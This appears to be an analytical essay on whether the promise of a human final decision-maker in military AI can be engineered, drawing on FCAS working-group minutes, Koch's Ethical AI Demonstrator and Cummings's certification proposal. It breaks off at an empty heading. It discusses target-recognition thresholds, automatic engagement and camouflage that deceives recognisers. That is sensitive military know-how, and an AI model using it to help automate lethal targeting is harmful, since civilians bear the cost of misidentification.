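# Keeping a human as the final decision-maker in military AI: can the principle be engineered?

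## What it means to keep a human as the final decision-maker

Armed forces increasingly use software that finds targets, ranks them and recommends attacks. Many of these forces and many of their suppliers promise that a human will remain the final decision-maker, meaning the person who must approve before a system uses force. Part of the reason is legal, since a machine cannot be held responsible for a breach of the law of war as a state or a person can. Specifying what an engineer should build to keep this promise is much harder than making it.

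The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), an air-combat programme of France, Germany and Spain, illustrates the difficulty. A working group on the responsible use of technology in FCAS met in Berlin on 28 October 2022. The minutes, the FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022), describe "Anthropocentrism" as the main pillar in FCAS. In design, the word means building a system around human responsibility, so that a person can understand what it does, make decisions and answer for its actions. One sentence in the minutes states that humans stay at the centre and will always remain the decision-maker, that operators want as much relief as possible, and that they want to trust that the software works and is certified.

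These terse, unattributed notes on a presentation are evidence of what people said in the room, not of a rule that anyone adopted. The colon between the operators' relief and their trust can be read as linking the two, since operators can only stop checking what they already trust.

That is also where the wishes start to conflict. An operator who studies the raw sensor images knows a good deal about them, but the work is slow and tiring. If software does the studying, the operator gets a label instead. As the machine takes over more of this work, the person knows less when deciding, and the decision depends more on trust in the software. If the operator trusts it completely, approval becomes a formality, but checking everything would save the operator no work. How much the wishes conflict depends largely on which work the machine takes over. A machine that handles navigation or radio traffic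 may free attention for the decision, and software that combines several sensors may show an operator something that no unaided person could see.

A year earlier, the same group had watched a demonstration in which the software recognised the target. According to the minutes of 1 October 2021 (FCAS Forum, 2021), it gave a percentage for the chance that a target was an SA-22, NATO's name for the Russian Pantsir, a vehicle-mounted air-defence system. The operator could confirm the target, reject it or ask for more information. The German air force had confirmed that recognising the target in this scene was hopeless without AI. Participants also remarked that nobody can expect operators to oversee all the AI and data processes during a mission, and that the person acting is legally responsible. That person would therefore be answerable for a judgement that he or she could not have made alone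 and could not fully check.

### FCAS and its working group

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) put its cost at €100 billion. A new crewed fighter was to fly with drones, and a "combat cloud" of secure links and shared software was to connect them with each other and with older aircraft. Spain joined in 2019. The three countries split their common work into seven pillars: the fighter, its engine, the drones, the combat cloud, simulation, sensors and stealth (Archambault, 2026, *The Restructuring of FCAS*). Airbus led the combat cloud, with Thales of France and Indra of Spain as partners. Participants at the 2021 meeting called AI and the cloud the "glue" of the whole system, which explains why questions about human control came up so early, even though FCAS looked from outside like an aircraft project.

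Airbus and the Fraunhofer Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics (FKIE), a German research institute, set up the working group in 2019, as the programme entered its joint concept study. They brought in officials from the German defence and foreign ministries, academics, non-governmental organisations and the church. The expert panel listed on the group's home page, the FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, includes a writer and a theologian as well as Airbus's chief architect for FCAS. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper by Airbus engineers Azzano, Boria and colleagues, describes the aim as "ethics by design", which meant turning ethical demands into working requirements and tying them to the orders under which a force fights. Designers would then receive these requirements along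 with the operational and technical ones. Airbus has an interest in hearing from the panel that its product can be built responsibly, but it also has the design drawings, which few outside critics of military AI ever see.

In June 2026 Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, abandoned the fighter after months of deadlock between Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, and France's Dassault Aviation. The companies had fought over control and specifications, and the governments wanted different aircraft. Merz said Germany did not need a nuclear-capable jet that could land on a carrier.

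Accounts differ on what remains of FCAS. A German official told AFP that the "actual core of FCAS" would continue as a "nervous system" linking aircraft and drones (*France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, 2026). On 17 July 2026, the two governments agreed at the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) to define a "European collaborative combat standard" with an open, modular architecture and shared interfaces for fighters and drones. Their text does not contain the words "combat cloud", but Merz listed the cloud that day among the work that would continue, according to Xinhua's *German, French leaders pledge closer defense cooperation* (2026).

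Archambault, writing for the German Council on Foreign Relations two weeks earlier, had called talk of continuing parts of the common project "illusory". By June the work had largely stopped and contracts had expired or were about to, so anything further would need new objectives and possibly new teams. *Combat Cloud* (Dumont, 2026), an openly pessimistic analysis that relies on press reports, described a €580 million German tender for a national combat cloud, closed to French firms. The political commitment to a shared network therefore remained in July 2026, although most of the old programme of work had stopped. The working group's home page does not show whether the group still meets, and the newest minutes there date from 31 March 2023.

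The problem the group took up arises in any network that passes a machine's identification of a target to a person who must act on it, regardless of the aircraft.

### One vehicle, from detection to attack

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a vehicle at the edge of a wood. The drone's software labels it an SA-22 with a score of 90 percent, and an operator must respond.

As described, the software is a decision-support system: it finds, ranks or recommends, and leaves the choice to a person. An autonomous weapon, in the usual sense, selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Azzano and colleagues remark that nobody can define lethal autonomous weapons unambiguously. The example of the vehicle by the wood helps to explain why, since both kinds of system could use identical recognition software, with the output going to a screen in one and to a launcher in the other.

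Armed forces divide an attack into a sequence called the targeting cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The drone finds an object of interest, establishes where and what it is, and tracks it if it drives away. Someone then targets it, which means deciding whether to attack and with what. A weapon engages it, and afterwards someone assesses the result. Azzano and colleagues place the software's detection and identification of targets in the find and fix steps. In October 2022, participants discussed a similar tool for recognising combat vehicles and noted that it would support only a very small part of targeting. It may support few of the tasks, but the human decision comes fourth in the sequence, and by then the software has supplied most of the information behind it.

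Two sets of rules apply to that decision: rules of engagement and the law of war. Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and how it may use force. They may be stricter than international law but can never permit what it forbids. The law of war includes the principles of distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

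A score of 90 percent does not establish that an attack would meet the requirements of either distinction or proportionality. An air-defence vehicle is a military object, so a correct label does much to establish distinction. Several states own the SA-22, however, which is why participants in the FCAS Forum noted in 2022 that such software needs data on which nation has which weapons. Proportionality depends on the expected harm to civilians, such as a family in the farmhouse next to the wood, and the label gives no information about them. The presenters of the 2021 demonstration conceded that their software only classified objects and that distinguishing between military and civilian was harder.

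A participant at the 2021 meeting thought the rules of engagement might at least say how high the confidence score must be. Someone on the legal side replied that such rules will never give a clear percentage, and that the person has to be sure and has to decide whether 70 or 80 percent is enough. The operators' side fairly pointed out that decisions made in fog, under stress or in a hurry have always rested on probability, with or without AI. But a pilot looking through fog can see why the view is poor, while a percentage alone does not show whether the doubt comes from bad weather, a poor camera angle or a type of vehicle missing from the training data.

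Even when the software's scores are accurate, the operator has to catch its mistakes. If it marks 100 vehicles at 90 percent, about ten of them are something else. In a scene like the one in the demonstration, the operator would have to find those ten using images in which an unaided person cannot recognise the target. The option to ask for more information, say from another sensor or a second pass, may then be more useful than the power to refuse.

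Engineers and lawyers describe the operator's role by its relation to a decision loop. With a human in the loop, the human decides, and the system doesn't fire at a target until the operator confirms. With a human on the loop, the system decides to attack and the operator can stop it, perhaps within a few seconds. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and no one can intervene. Read strictly, the promise that humans always remain the decision-maker fits only a human in the loop. Azzano and colleagues set a looser requirement of meaningful human control, "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop", at the key points of the design.

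A person has meaningful human control when they have enough understanding, time and power to intervene that they are responsible for the outcome. An operator can have or lack this control whether they are in the loop or on it. For example, an operator in the loop may lack it if they have three seconds to decide and don't know what the 90 percent is based on, while an operator on the loop may have it if they have watched the wood for an hour and have time to call off the attack. Promising a "human in the loop" therefore specifies the person's position without guaranteeing that they can decide anything.

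### Requirements, certificates and trust

An engineering requirement states what a system must do, precisely enough for someone to check. "Humans remain at the centre" is not yet that precise. An example that would qualify is "The launcher shall not fire unless an operator has confirmed this target in the past 60 seconds." Verification means showing by test, analysis or inspection that a system meets a requirement. Engineers could verify this one fairly easily by sending the launcher every kind of unconfirmed and expired command and checking whether it ever fires.

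The requirement "The operator shall understand why the software marked the vehicle" is different because engineers would also have to test a person, who may be tired, new to the job or very good at it. They would need to define what counts as understanding, in which situations it is required and how many operators out of a hundred must achieve it. The launcher requirement guarantees that somebody pressed a button, but a designer who wants the press to reflect a judgement also needs something like this second requirement.

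Certification is a formal finding by an outside authority that a system meets set standards for a stated use. The stated use matters because an operator would learn little about how software performs in fog from a certificate for recognising vehicles in clear weather. At the 2021 meeting, the presenters gave weather as an example when they asked where their software would and would not work.

Certificates are one reason an operator might trust a system, but trust, the operator's willingness to rely on the system, is different from trustworthiness, which is how far the system deserves that reliance. An operator can distrust good software and dismiss correct warnings, or trust poor software and confirm its mistakes. Designers should aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Trust in the system's identification of a vehicle might be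 high on an open road and low under netting, because clever camouflage can deceive target recognition, as participants noted in October 2022.

The best-known failure of calibration is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. In the running example, the operator notices a crane arm on the truck where the missile tubes should be, but confirms the target anyway because the screen shows 90 percent. Certification could make this worse if operators take it to mean that the system is right in the case at hand.

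One common proposal is explainable AI, methods that show which inputs or features led to a model's output. A participant in 2021 complained that the demonstration gave a percentage but no reasons, and the presenters said they planned to add them. Another asked whether an explanation could help an operator judge a result based on scarce data, as military data often are. Others questioned the percentages themselves, since 80 percent sounds high to some people and low to others. They proposed training operators before a mission to understand what a given score does and does not mean.

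Responses to these difficulties fall roughly into four positions. One is to design the principle in from the start by giving engineers ethical requirements along with the technical ones. Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, has developed this approach in theory, and the Ethical AI Demonstrator shows it on screen. Another relies on certification, on the grounds that an operator who cannot inspect software during a mission can trust an authority that examined it beforehand. A third would move human judgement to command and design, where people have time to set the limits within which a machine may act. Finally, some critics argue that a final human decision is not enough, because a person can approve every strike and still have almost no influence over what the software proposes.

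## The case for designing the principle in from the start

Wolfgang Koch has made the fullest case that engineers can design human responsibility into a weapon system from the start. He trained as a physicist and for many years led research on sensor data fusion, the mathematics of combining readings from radars, cameras and other sensors into one picture. His institute, Fraunhofer FKIE, develops this kind of software for defence, so he knows the problem unusually well but also has a stake in the answer.

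The retired German air force general Ansgar Rieks begins his argument with the speed of combat. In a joint interview with Koch, Ethics and Armed Forces' *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act* (2024), he rejects the idea that a ban on AI would keep humans in the loop. He says that opponents would use AI anyway, and that he would then have met his responsibility in full but lost every conflict. Without machine help, people would formally remain in charge of a battle that moved too fast for them to follow.

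Armed forces already use fire-and-forget missiles, which find their own way to the target after launch and which nobody can call back. Koch (2024), in *Information Fusion for Defence*, also suggests that smarter weapons might let people act responsibly "until the final weapon effect is released". If so, a weapon with more AI could leave a person with more control than these missiles do.

### Why only a person can be responsible

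*Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) bases its theory on an analysis of the word "responsibility". Koch traces the word to the courtroom, where a judge calls on someone to respond to questions about what they did. He then asks who bears responsibility, for whom, and to whom. The bearer must have been able to act otherwise, which for Koch requires free will. People bear responsibility for other people, and only indirectly for animals, cultural heritage or the environment. They must justify their actions to a personal authority that can judge them.

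A machine fits none of these roles. In *AI-based Defense Systems*, a 2021 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Koch wrote that assistance systems will always be "something" and never "somebody", however sophisticated they become. One can agree without sharing his view of free will. The British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory reaches the same conclusion more simply. Under its principles, as summarised in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), humans are responsible for what military AI does because nobody can hold the AI morally accountable.

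If responsibility is a relation between persons, a system meant for responsible use has to be designed around persons. Koch therefore calls responsible design anthropocentric by definition. In his 2023 slides, *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung*, he lists anthropocentrism as a pillar of AI-driven air combat alongside algorithms, data and computing power, which puts it among the things engineers have to supply.

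They cannot yet work out from the definition what to build, so Koch asks how people can decide well according to what they recognise as true. A picture of the battlefield is "true" if it matches the actual situation, and a choice is "good" if it complies with the applicable norms. The system should help a person with both. For the vehicle at the edge of the wood, this means that the label must match the vehicle, and the decision to attack or hold back must comply with the law and the rules of engagement.

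For Koch, this person can be outside the cockpit. In the interview with Rieks, he gives the example of a frigate under attack from missiles that skim the sea. The crew sees them so late that the ship's defences must run fully automatically. But a commander switches those defences on, and will not do so when the ship arrives in Kiel during the city's sailing festival. Other people chose the settings earlier. *Who Decides What to Do?* (Koch and Matter, 2024) likewise spreads responsibility across a system's design, its deployment and the consequences of its use.

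### Assistance for the mind and the will

Koch divides the machines into two kinds. "Cognitive" machines combine data from sensors, observers and the mission plan into a picture of the situation. "Volitive" machines (from the Latin for "will") turn a person's overall decision into a chain of automatic commands. In the running example, a cognitive machine shows the commander a probable SA-22 beside the wood. If the commander orders a closer look, a volitive machine picks a drone, steers it there, points its camera and reserves a radio link for the images. Parts of both kinds already exist. Koch wants the machines to take over routine and high-volume tasks so that people can concentrate on perceiving and deciding.

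Both can go wrong. Koch lists corrupted data, programming errors, and algorithms that show objects that do not exist or miss real ones. An enemy may also take over a sensor and feed in false data. He therefore adds two checks. "Reflective" assistance tests whether the picture is reliable, plausible and free of tampering, and "normative" assistance tests the options for action against the rules. Koch calls the ability to detect such faults "artificial self-criticism", and he thinks it works only if the people using the system stay critical too. In his 2021 essay, he warns that AI must not "dumb down" its users.

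From this he derives three tasks for engineers. They should design automation that lets people master each situation mentally and emotionally, and identify technical principles that make responsible use easier. They should also guarantee that the people in charge keep "full superiority of information" and superiority in deciding and acting.

Koch also sets four requirements for the finished system. It must give people enough awareness of the situation to act responsibly, identify responsible options, make its proposals plausible throughout, and withstand failure and hostile interference. These are useful headings for a designer, but none yet includes a number or a test. He notes that his approach partly matches IEEE 7000, a standard process for bringing ethical concerns into system design.

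The theory does not stop normative assistance from applying the rules to wrong information. If the cognitive machine has labelled a crane truck as an SA-22, a flawless check of the rules will approve an attack on the truck. Catching the error therefore depends largely on whether reflective assistance draws on information other than the mistaken label, such as data from a second kind of sensor.

### Rules of engagement as thresholds

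Koch comes closest to working code when he discusses rules of engagement, a part he credits the German lawyer Tassilo Singer with inspiring. In a chapter of Färber, Singer and colleagues' *Künstlich-intelligente Maschinen?* (2022), Singer complains that the debate on military AI usually neglects the basic question of how well engineers can transfer rules into it.

Koch thinks some rules are easier to program than others. A no-fly zone is easy because software only has to compare a position with a boundary. He expects that programmers could translate a large portion of the rules for carrying out a mission into code. He even considers programming the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, which would require someone to supply criteria and a threshold. For example, the system might classify a target as a combatant only above a certain probability, and be unable to attack automatically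 below it.

Koch points out that military reporting procedures already contain such thresholds in words, and even assign them numbers:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| "possibly" | below 30% |
| "likely" | 30–90% |
| "probable" | above 90% |

These bands may be adequate for a scout's report, but they are too coarse for authorizing an attack. "Likely" includes a target at 31 percent, which is probably something else. "Probable" covers both a target at 91 percent and one at 99.9 percent, although the first identification is about 90 times as likely to be wrong.

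Koch himself raises the objection that a finer threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. Suppose the scores are accurate and the system attacks only at 98 percent or above. Each attack then has at most a 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, so 100 attacks will include up to two mistakes on average. Raising the threshold to 99.9 percent lowers that maximum average to one in 1,000, but the system will then pass over many real air-defence vehicles, which can keep shooting. Whoever sets the threshold decides how to trade one harm against the other for all later attacks.

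Human pilots make mistakes too, and a written threshold has the advantage that people can debate it before anyone dies. Rieks wondered in the interview whether a measurable algorithm, developed with many experts, might be better than a "sometimes volatile single person". Koch was more aware of the legal obstacle. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that would have given pilots rules for shooting down an aircraft used in a terrorist attack, and he reads the judgment as a ban on turning such decisions into algorithms.

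Proportionality is one of the rules that Koch thinks engineers cannot translate. Software could estimate how many people are in the farmhouse beside the wood. To apply proportionality, it would also have to weigh their lives against the military advantage of destroying one air-defence vehicle, and the two have no common unit. The advantage may also change within the hour, such as when friendly aircraft no longer need to fly past. Koch calls decisions about values a hurdle that, from today's point of view, nobody can cross.

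Koch therefore proposes combining several measures. Translatable rules and their thresholds would form a "box" around the automation. If anyone tampered with the controls, the system would block automatic attacks until someone unlocked it with special keys. Developers would test the whole system in simulations and in real life, outsiders would audit it, and operators would train on it. At first, an assistant would handle only the simple rules, leaving the complex part to the human, and the operator could look up the information behind each result. The system might take over more as operators came to understand it and trust it more. Koch gives no measure of when that trust would be deserved, and operators may come to trust a system simply because no difficult case has come up yet.

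By 2024 he had become more confident. His essay that year calls for an automatic, instant check of which options are legal, and for a warning to soldiers who choose an illegal one. He told *Ethics and Armed Forces* that algorithms can already determine what complies with the law and the rules of engagement. But if the software still does not assess proportionality, the check covers only part of the law. An operator who sees "compliant" on the screen could easily assume that it covers all of the law, so the display would need to show that proportionality still has to be judged.

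### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

The FCAS working group decided in April 2021 to build a simulator that would let people try such assistance. The trade site TheBigRedGuide reported that Airbus had contracted Fraunhofer FKIE and DMI Solutions to develop it, and that former fighter pilots would take part. The group discussed a first version in October 2022 and a second in March 2023, according to *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (2023), a set of slides by Koch and Thomas Grohs, who was Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS.

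Their slides describe a mission to destroy an enemy power relay station near a town called Affoltern. The enemy is gathering SA-22 batteries around the town while a drone watches from high above. An SA-22 carries 12 missiles and two double-barrelled cannon, and can launch about four to six seconds after acquiring a target. It is also hard to recognise, because crews may cover the weapons with a tarpaulin and use different camouflage patterns, and many civilian and friendly trucks look similar. Some SA-22s, such as those of the United Arab Emirates, are mounted on German trucks.

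*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a demonstrator in which the user plays the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the main force to find hostile air defences. Military vehicles stand among civilian infrastructure. The images come from a synthetic video that the team recorded in an Airbus pilot-training environment, where a scripted aircraft carries a movable camera over a ground scene that the developers laid out by hand.

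An Airbus program searches this video for targets. A convolutional neural network converts an image into numbers that describe its visual features, and a support vector machine uses those numbers to sort objects into classes. Other software keeps each detection steady as the video moves and calculates its latitude and longitude so that it can appear on a map.

The operator sees the video with the detected vehicles marked, a list of the detections on the left and an explanation on the right. Three buttons let the operator confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation, much the same choice as in the 2021 demonstration. The third button lets the operator express doubt without declaring the software wrong.

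#### How the explanation works

The explanation is a heatmap, an image in which colour shows which areas most influenced the recogniser's output. Osswald and colleagues received the recogniser as a black box, so they could see its inputs and outputs but not the calculation between them. They therefore chose LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a method that works on any model without access to its internal workings.

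For an image, LIME usually works as follows:

1. It divides the image into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. One patch might cover the missile tubes and another some of the trees.
2. It makes many copies of the image and hides a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the recogniser on every copy and records the score for "SA-22".
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the patches left visible.
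5. It colours each patch according to its weight in that formula.

The formula has the form

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and w₁ is how much the patch adds to the score. LIME sets the weights so that the formula's predictions match the recogniser's real scores as closely as possible, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original image. Suppose the score falls from 90 to 35 percent when the tubes are hidden, but only to 88 percent when the trees are hidden. The tubes then get a large weight and appear bright on the heatmap, while the trees stay dark.

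The heatmap can expose a recogniser that relies on the wrong thing. If the trees light up and the truck does not, the operator has a good reason to reject the result. The method is less helpful when the recogniser uses the right part of the image but misidentifies the object. A crane arm mistaken for missile tubes would light up just as the tubes would. The operator still has to judge what the highlighted object is, which may be impossible from the image. The simple formula also only approximates a much more complicated calculation, and the approximation is valid for only one image.

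#### What the demonstrator leaves out

Koch's 2022 design included a richer dialogue with the operator, who could enlarge the image, add other data sources and see which sensor had "tipped the scales" towards calling an object hostile. The operator could also check the rules of engagement, as far as fixed algorithms allowed, and confirm the result. Users would search for vehicles with and without AI to allow a comparison. Osswald and colleagues describe the three buttons and the heatmap, but not the rules check or the comparison.

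All three buttons let the operator respond only to something the software has already found. If it overlooks an SA-22 under a tarpaulin, no marker appears and the operator has nothing to reject. Koch raised a related concern in 2022, writing that only the AI designated targets and that people could regard this as unethical. He wanted the team to examine manual designation as well.

The interface also collects users' reactions, which could show whether operators reject false detections more often when they see a heatmap or merely take longer to confirm them. Osswald and colleagues report no such results, and neither do Koch's accounts from 2024. Koch told *Ethics and Armed Forces* that operators gain confidence by working with the demonstrator, but without a record of their mistakes, nobody can tell whether that confidence is justified.

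It may be fairer to judge the demonstrator as a tool for discussion. Koch called it an "Ethical AI Requirement Definator" for the air force, researchers and industry, and his slides with Grohs list its purposes as showing ethically relevant requirements and making users familiar with AI. A pilot who rejects a heatmap as useless gives the engineers information that a list of principles would not. By July 2024, however, the project had examined only how operators observe a situation and make sense of it. It had not yet examined how they decide and act, the steps on which the promise of a human final decision-maker depends.

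### Enabling a good decision and ensuring one

Koch's theory implies that no design can ensure a good decision. If responsibility requires a free choice, a system that left the operator only one option would remove the responsibility it was meant to protect. Koch also holds that responsible people must be willing to act well when rules are missing or contradict each other, so following the software's rules cannot be enough. He therefore claims only that good systems "encourage" acceptable use. Experiments are needed to show whether they encourage it enough to matter, and the demonstrator has not yet provided that evidence.

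He would fill the gap with education, so that soldiers acquire virtues such as prudence and justice as trained habits, partly by facing dilemmas in a simulation before a mission. He compares the operator and the AI to a hunter and a dog. The hunter cannot know exactly what goes on inside the animal, but learns through experience how to work with it. The comparison fits a recogniser that behaves consistently, but fits less well if an update changes the software overnight or an enemy has studied how to deceive it.

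Giving operators enough time is a harder problem. Koch wants soldiers to weigh each recommendation themselves rather than confirm it out of trust. A screenshot of the demonstrator shows four detections at once. If an operator spent 30 seconds on each heatmap, the four would take two minutes, but an SA-22 can launch within seconds of acquiring its target. A quicker look would protect the drone but leave less time for the judgement the design is supposed to support.

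In his 2024 essay, Koch concludes that machines must make some combat decisions automatically. People decide beforehand whether to use such a system and how to configure it, and the operator "represents the 'human in the loop'" by overruling it when necessary, a role usually called a human on the loop. In 2021 he had already called it misleading for official documents to demand that operators of unmanned aircraft be able to intervene immediately at all times. Yet the same essay reports a basic consensus in Germany and partner nations that the final decision on armed force must be reserved for a human.

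Koch reconciles these positions through "accountable responsibility", which requires that a distinct "somebody" always be responsible. That person may be the commander who switched the system on. Koch's approach could therefore ensure that someone answers for every attack, but it would give a human the final decision on each attack only when there is time for a human to make it. This falls short of the FCAS group's statement that humans will *always* remain the decision-maker.

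His third task is difficult even when there is time. The operator cannot know more than the system, because cognitive machines exist to process more data than people can. "Full superiority of information" might instead mean that the operator can look up everything relevant to a decision. But Koch wrote in 2024 that full explainability seems to be "an unfulfillable promise", and that explanation methods can at best turn a black box into a grey one. An engineer would have to replace the guarantee with a more modest requirement, such as a list of the facts that an operator must be able to obtain within a set time.

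Rieks described a German air force trial of AI in planning operations, in which the operators said that its suggestions always matched what they would have chosen themselves. This made Rieks uneasy, because an adviser that only repeats a person's own view is no help. The agreement also reveals little, because the operators may have been right about what they would have chosen, or they may have found the suggestions convincing only once they had seen them. To find out which, the testers would have needed to record the operators' choices before showing them the suggestions, and to include some suggestions that were wrong.

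Operators who do disagree with an AI's advice face what Rieks called a lose-lose situation. People will ask why they trusted the machine if they follow bad advice, or why they ignored it if they reject good advice. He wants the AI to indicate how certain it is, a culture that expects it to make mistakes, and a human who can always override it. Indicating certainty is an engineering task, but the culture depends on how superiors and courts treat operators afterwards.

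Koch's more recent statements are more about the organisation around the system than the operator's screen. In November 2025 he spoke at the PMRExpo trade fair about accountability as a design principle for defence technology. In a June 2026 interview for the industry newsletter *Driving Vision News* (Dickmann, 2026), he said that developers must consider regulatory approval and algorithm certification from the start, and that one major German drone programme had failed because of these issues. Asked how to persuade an authority to approve a system whose behaviour nobody can prove in advance, he proposed keeping traceable records of training data, protecting the data from contamination and clearly defining who is responsible.

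## The case for resting trust on certification

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, is now a professor of engineering at George Mason University. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she calls meaningful human control an "illusory concept" and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. Before anyone uses an autonomous weapon, its makers and the armed forces would have to prove that it performs better than a person would in similar circumstances. Her own work in the F/A-18 included getting a radar-guided missile close to its target, launching it and leaving before the enemy could hit her. She doubts that anyone can supervise a weapon well in such conditions.

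### Meaningful human certification

Cummings builds her argument on two disasters. In April 1994, American F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. One controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. Humans had full control of the weapons, but they were under time pressure, which Cummings points out can make people overlook relevant information.

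In May 1999, a satellite-guided American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps had led to the wrong coordinates, and a review failed to catch the error, even though nobody had to identify a moving target in seconds. A pilot on such a mission can call off the attack, but is also flying to the release point and watching for enemy missiles. Cummings concludes that the pilot's consent adds little, and that people exercise more control earlier, when they choose the targets and the conditions for attacking them.

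Cummings wants certification at both stages. A senior official would certify that a target is legitimate, and engineers would certify that the weapon can identify and engage it "with better than human odds". The Tomahawk cruise missile already meets that standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. It flies more than 1,000 miles and hits within metres by matching the scene below to stored images, without machine learning. For moving or unexpected targets, a weapon would have to be significantly better than people at identifying them, reacting to events and following the rules of engagement. If one ever met that standard, Cummings thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. She would also end the indemnity that protects American manufacturers when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

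Cummings said that computer vision based on machine learning failed this test in 2019, so she was not arguing for the immediate use of weapons that rely on it. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) again calls for certification, arguing that weapons move too fast for people to oversee. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, she argues for keeping generative AI out of weapons until engineers can predict when it will make things up. Much of her evidence of such models' limits comes from GPT-4 and is out of date, but her condition is that engineers can predict the errors, and a model can make fewer errors without making them more predictable.

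Operators have a practical reason to want certificates. An operator with seconds to respond cannot read the code, inspect the training data or repeat the tests, a limit that participants in the FCAS working group acknowledged in 2021. The EU's civil aviation regulator, EASA (2026), applies similar logic to the AI tools that aviation companies use. A tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but if people rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk.

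According to the minutes of the FCAS Forum's October 2022 meeting, the Patriot air-defence system had used automation for 30 years without raising significant issues. But Cummings notes that people have disputed how accurate such systems are, and long service is weaker evidence than a test designed to find faults.

### How engineers certify ordinary airborne software

Airline passengers cannot audit software either, and they rely on a process that civil aviation has developed over decades. Its main software standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published in 2011. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst effect sets the software's level, which determines how much evidence the developers must produce.

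| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
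| E | None | DO-178C sets no objectives |

Suppose developers applied this process to the earlier requirement that a launcher shall not fire unless an operator has confirmed the target in the past 60 seconds. They would break it into smaller requirements, such as comparing the time of the confirmation with the clock. Programmers would write code for each, and a record would link every requirement to its code and every piece of code to a requirement. An auditor could then use the record to find out why any line of code was there.

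Testers write tests from the requirements. They try confirmations that are 59 and 61 seconds old, as well as abnormal inputs, such as a clock that jumps backwards. A tool records which parts of the code run during the tests, a measure called structural coverage. If some code never runs, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose.

At level A, the testers must also show that each condition affects the outcome on its own. If the launcher may fire only when the confirmation is for the right target and is still fresh, testers would have to show that it refuses both a fresh confirmation for the wrong target and an expired one for the right target.

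The certificate means that the developers stated what the software should do, built only that, and checked it with a rigour that matches the danger. It does not measure how often the software fails, and DO-178C explicitly does not assign a failure rate to a level.

### Where a learned model breaks the chain

SAE International, an engineering body, and EUROCAE have run a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019, under the names G-34 and WG-114. According to their slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), learned models differ from ordinary software at the detailed design. People write ordinary software's detailed design for other people to read and can trace the code to the requirements, but a machine develops a learned model's detailed design, and nobody can trace it directly to the function's purpose.

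The difficulty starts with the requirements. Developers can require a recogniser to identify 98 percent of SA-22s, but they cannot break this down into instructions for a programmer, because nobody can specify in pixels what missile tubes look like under a tarpaulin. Instead, they collect labelled images and adjust the model's weights, which may number in the millions, until its outputs match the labels. The images therefore take the place of detailed requirements, and if every SA-22 in them stands on sand, the model may learn to use sand as a cue.

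An auditor cannot trace a particular line of a neural network's code to a specific requirement. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and it would be the same if the model recognised cats instead of air-defence vehicles. The weights determine what the model recognises, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. For the same reason, structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, is not a meaningful measure here. A single photograph of an empty field would run almost all the code, so the tests could reach 100 percent coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the model would respond to the next photograph.

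Tests based on requirements become less informative too. Testers of the launcher know from the requirement that its behaviour should change at 60 seconds. A recogniser also has boundaries at which its answer changes, but nobody wrote them down. Cummings's essay in Technology and Society describes a deep-learning program that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal poses but made mistakes when they were in unusual ones. She writes that a bus on its side, though rare on the road, is typical of a battlefield.

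An enemy makes certification harder because, unlike the weather, it can change the inputs on purpose. An opponent who learns that a recogniser fails under netting will buy netting. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) quotes American policy as requiring autonomous weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can try the countermeasures they think of, but the enemy may think of others after the certificate is issued.

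### How many tests would be enough?

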